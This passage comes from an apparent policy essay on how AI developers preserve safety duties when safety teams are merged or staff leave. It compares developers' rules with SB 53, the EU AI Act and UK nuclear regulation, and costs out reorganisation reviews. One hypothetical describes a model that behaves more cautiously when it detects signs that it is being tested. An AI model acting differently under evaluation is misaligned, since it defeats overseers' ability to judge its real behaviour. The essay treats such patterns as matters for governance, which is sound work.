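Without any of the measures above, engineers finish the repair two weeks after she leaves, but nobody remembers to restart the check. Because it raises no alerts, the agents appear to be behaving well. With a register, the concern has a new owner and a deadline, and the merged team's manager gets a reminder if the deadline passes. It would be even better if the check switched itself back on after a fixed period, so that nobody had to remember.

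The second concern is about contractors, one of whose test environments once had an internet connection that nobody had noticed. The safety lead now has to approve each new environment as a result. After she leaves, requests pile up in her old account. Under pressure from researchers, her successor drops the approval step, which looks like a pointless formality, and the next environment also has an open internet connection.

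If a merger of teams would leave a safety approval without an owner, a developer that has mapped its safety duties will know this before the merger. Whoever takes over the approval can learn from the incident record why it exists. They can then replace it with something quicker that still serves the original purpose, such as a one-hour check by a security engineer.

The third concern is harder to pass on. In 11 transcripts, a model seems to behave more cautiously when it detects signs that it is being tested. The safety lead isn't sure the pattern is real, so she has told only her deputy. If the deputy moves to another group in the merger and no one asks about unfinished work, the transcripts stay in a folder and the model goes on sale without anyone investigating the pattern further.

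With two weeks of overlap, she and her successor read the transcripts together. His summary of the concern shows that he thought it was about the model refusing requests. She corrects him and he runs another test, but the result is unclear. The research director sees the result and the original concern, judges the risk acceptable and releases the model on schedule.

The measures got this warning to someone who could act, but they couldn't ensure that the director made the right decision. They also created a record of who accepted the risk and why, which the next investigator can use if customers encounter the same behaviour.

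If the company had dismissed the safety lead without notice, there would have been no overlap and possibly no exit interview. The register and incident record could still preserve the first two concerns if she had kept both up to date, but the third would depend on her deputy. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 shows why a company cannot leave all this work until someone's last two weeks.

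### What safety frameworks and laws require

No large AI developer appears to have published a rule requiring a safety review before it merges, closes or shrinks a safety team, though some may have internal rules. OpenAI's provision for reappointing members of its Safety Advisory Group covers only that senior committee, and doesn't provide a deputy for the head of a monitoring team. Anthropic has put one executive in charge of its main safety policy, but that doesn't by itself provide a successor.

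California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, including a description of the internal governance that puts it into practice. They must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version and their reasons. A reorganisation might therefore lead to a public explanation, but only if it materially changed the framework, and the explanation could come afterwards. The law does not require a minimum number of safety staff, succession plans or an advance review of a reorganisation.

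The European Union comes somewhat closer. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but has no specific rule on how they staff this work. The accompanying voluntary code of practice asks signatories to assign clear responsibilities for these risks and provide suitable resources, including people, but it gives regulators no power like ONR's to halt a reorganisation. New York's RAISE Act is not yet in force.

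If a British nuclear operator moved its safety organisation under a different executive, as OpenAI did in July 2026, the change would probably fall into one of the top two categories. The operator would have to involve the regulator, ONR, beforehand and justify the change in writing. An AI developer can announce a similar move to its staff and carry it out the same day.

### Would reviews slow a developer down?

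A company that releases new models every few months may reorganise just as often, and its managers could reasonably object to filling in a form each time. Some delay is unavoidable, but a long review has safety drawbacks, because staff work under uncertainty and a useful reorganisation starts later. For example, if OpenAI's July merger helped safety staff catch problems earlier, a review would have postponed that benefit.

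The cost depends mostly on whether the company reviews every change in the same depth. Suppose that a developer makes 200 organisational changes a year. If it screens 180 minor ones in ten minutes each, spends four hours on each of 18 more serious ones and gives two major ones 80 hours each, the total is

30 + 72 + 160 = 262 hours,

or about 15% of one person's working year. Giving all 200 the full 80 hours would take 16,000 hours, the work of about nine people. The Safety Directors Forum accordingly recommends "minimum bureaucracy" for minor changes. HSE suggests keeping an up-to-date register of people and their safety duties, so that reviewers don't have to start again each time.

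Some parts of a reorganisation can go ahead before the review is finished. A developer can announce a new manager immediately but leave the old team in charge of stopping dangerous runs until its replacements have passed a drill. It can also make an emergency change at once and review it the next day, although too many emergencies would suggest that managers were avoiding the review.

The worry about paperwork is more serious, because a review can look thorough without making anyone safer, as the Nimrod audits did. Even in Britain's nuclear industry, which has a legal duty and a regulator, the Safety Directors Forum reports that managers still complete many reviews only after making the change. The Forum blames a poor understanding of why the process matters, and suggests counting these late reviews as a warning sign.

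A developer can also test whether the review worked. A few days after a merger, someone could send a realistic, unannounced test alert through the new arrangements and ask three people at random who now owns a particular open concern. If the alert reaches a closed account or the three people give different answers, the review has failed, even if every manager signed it.
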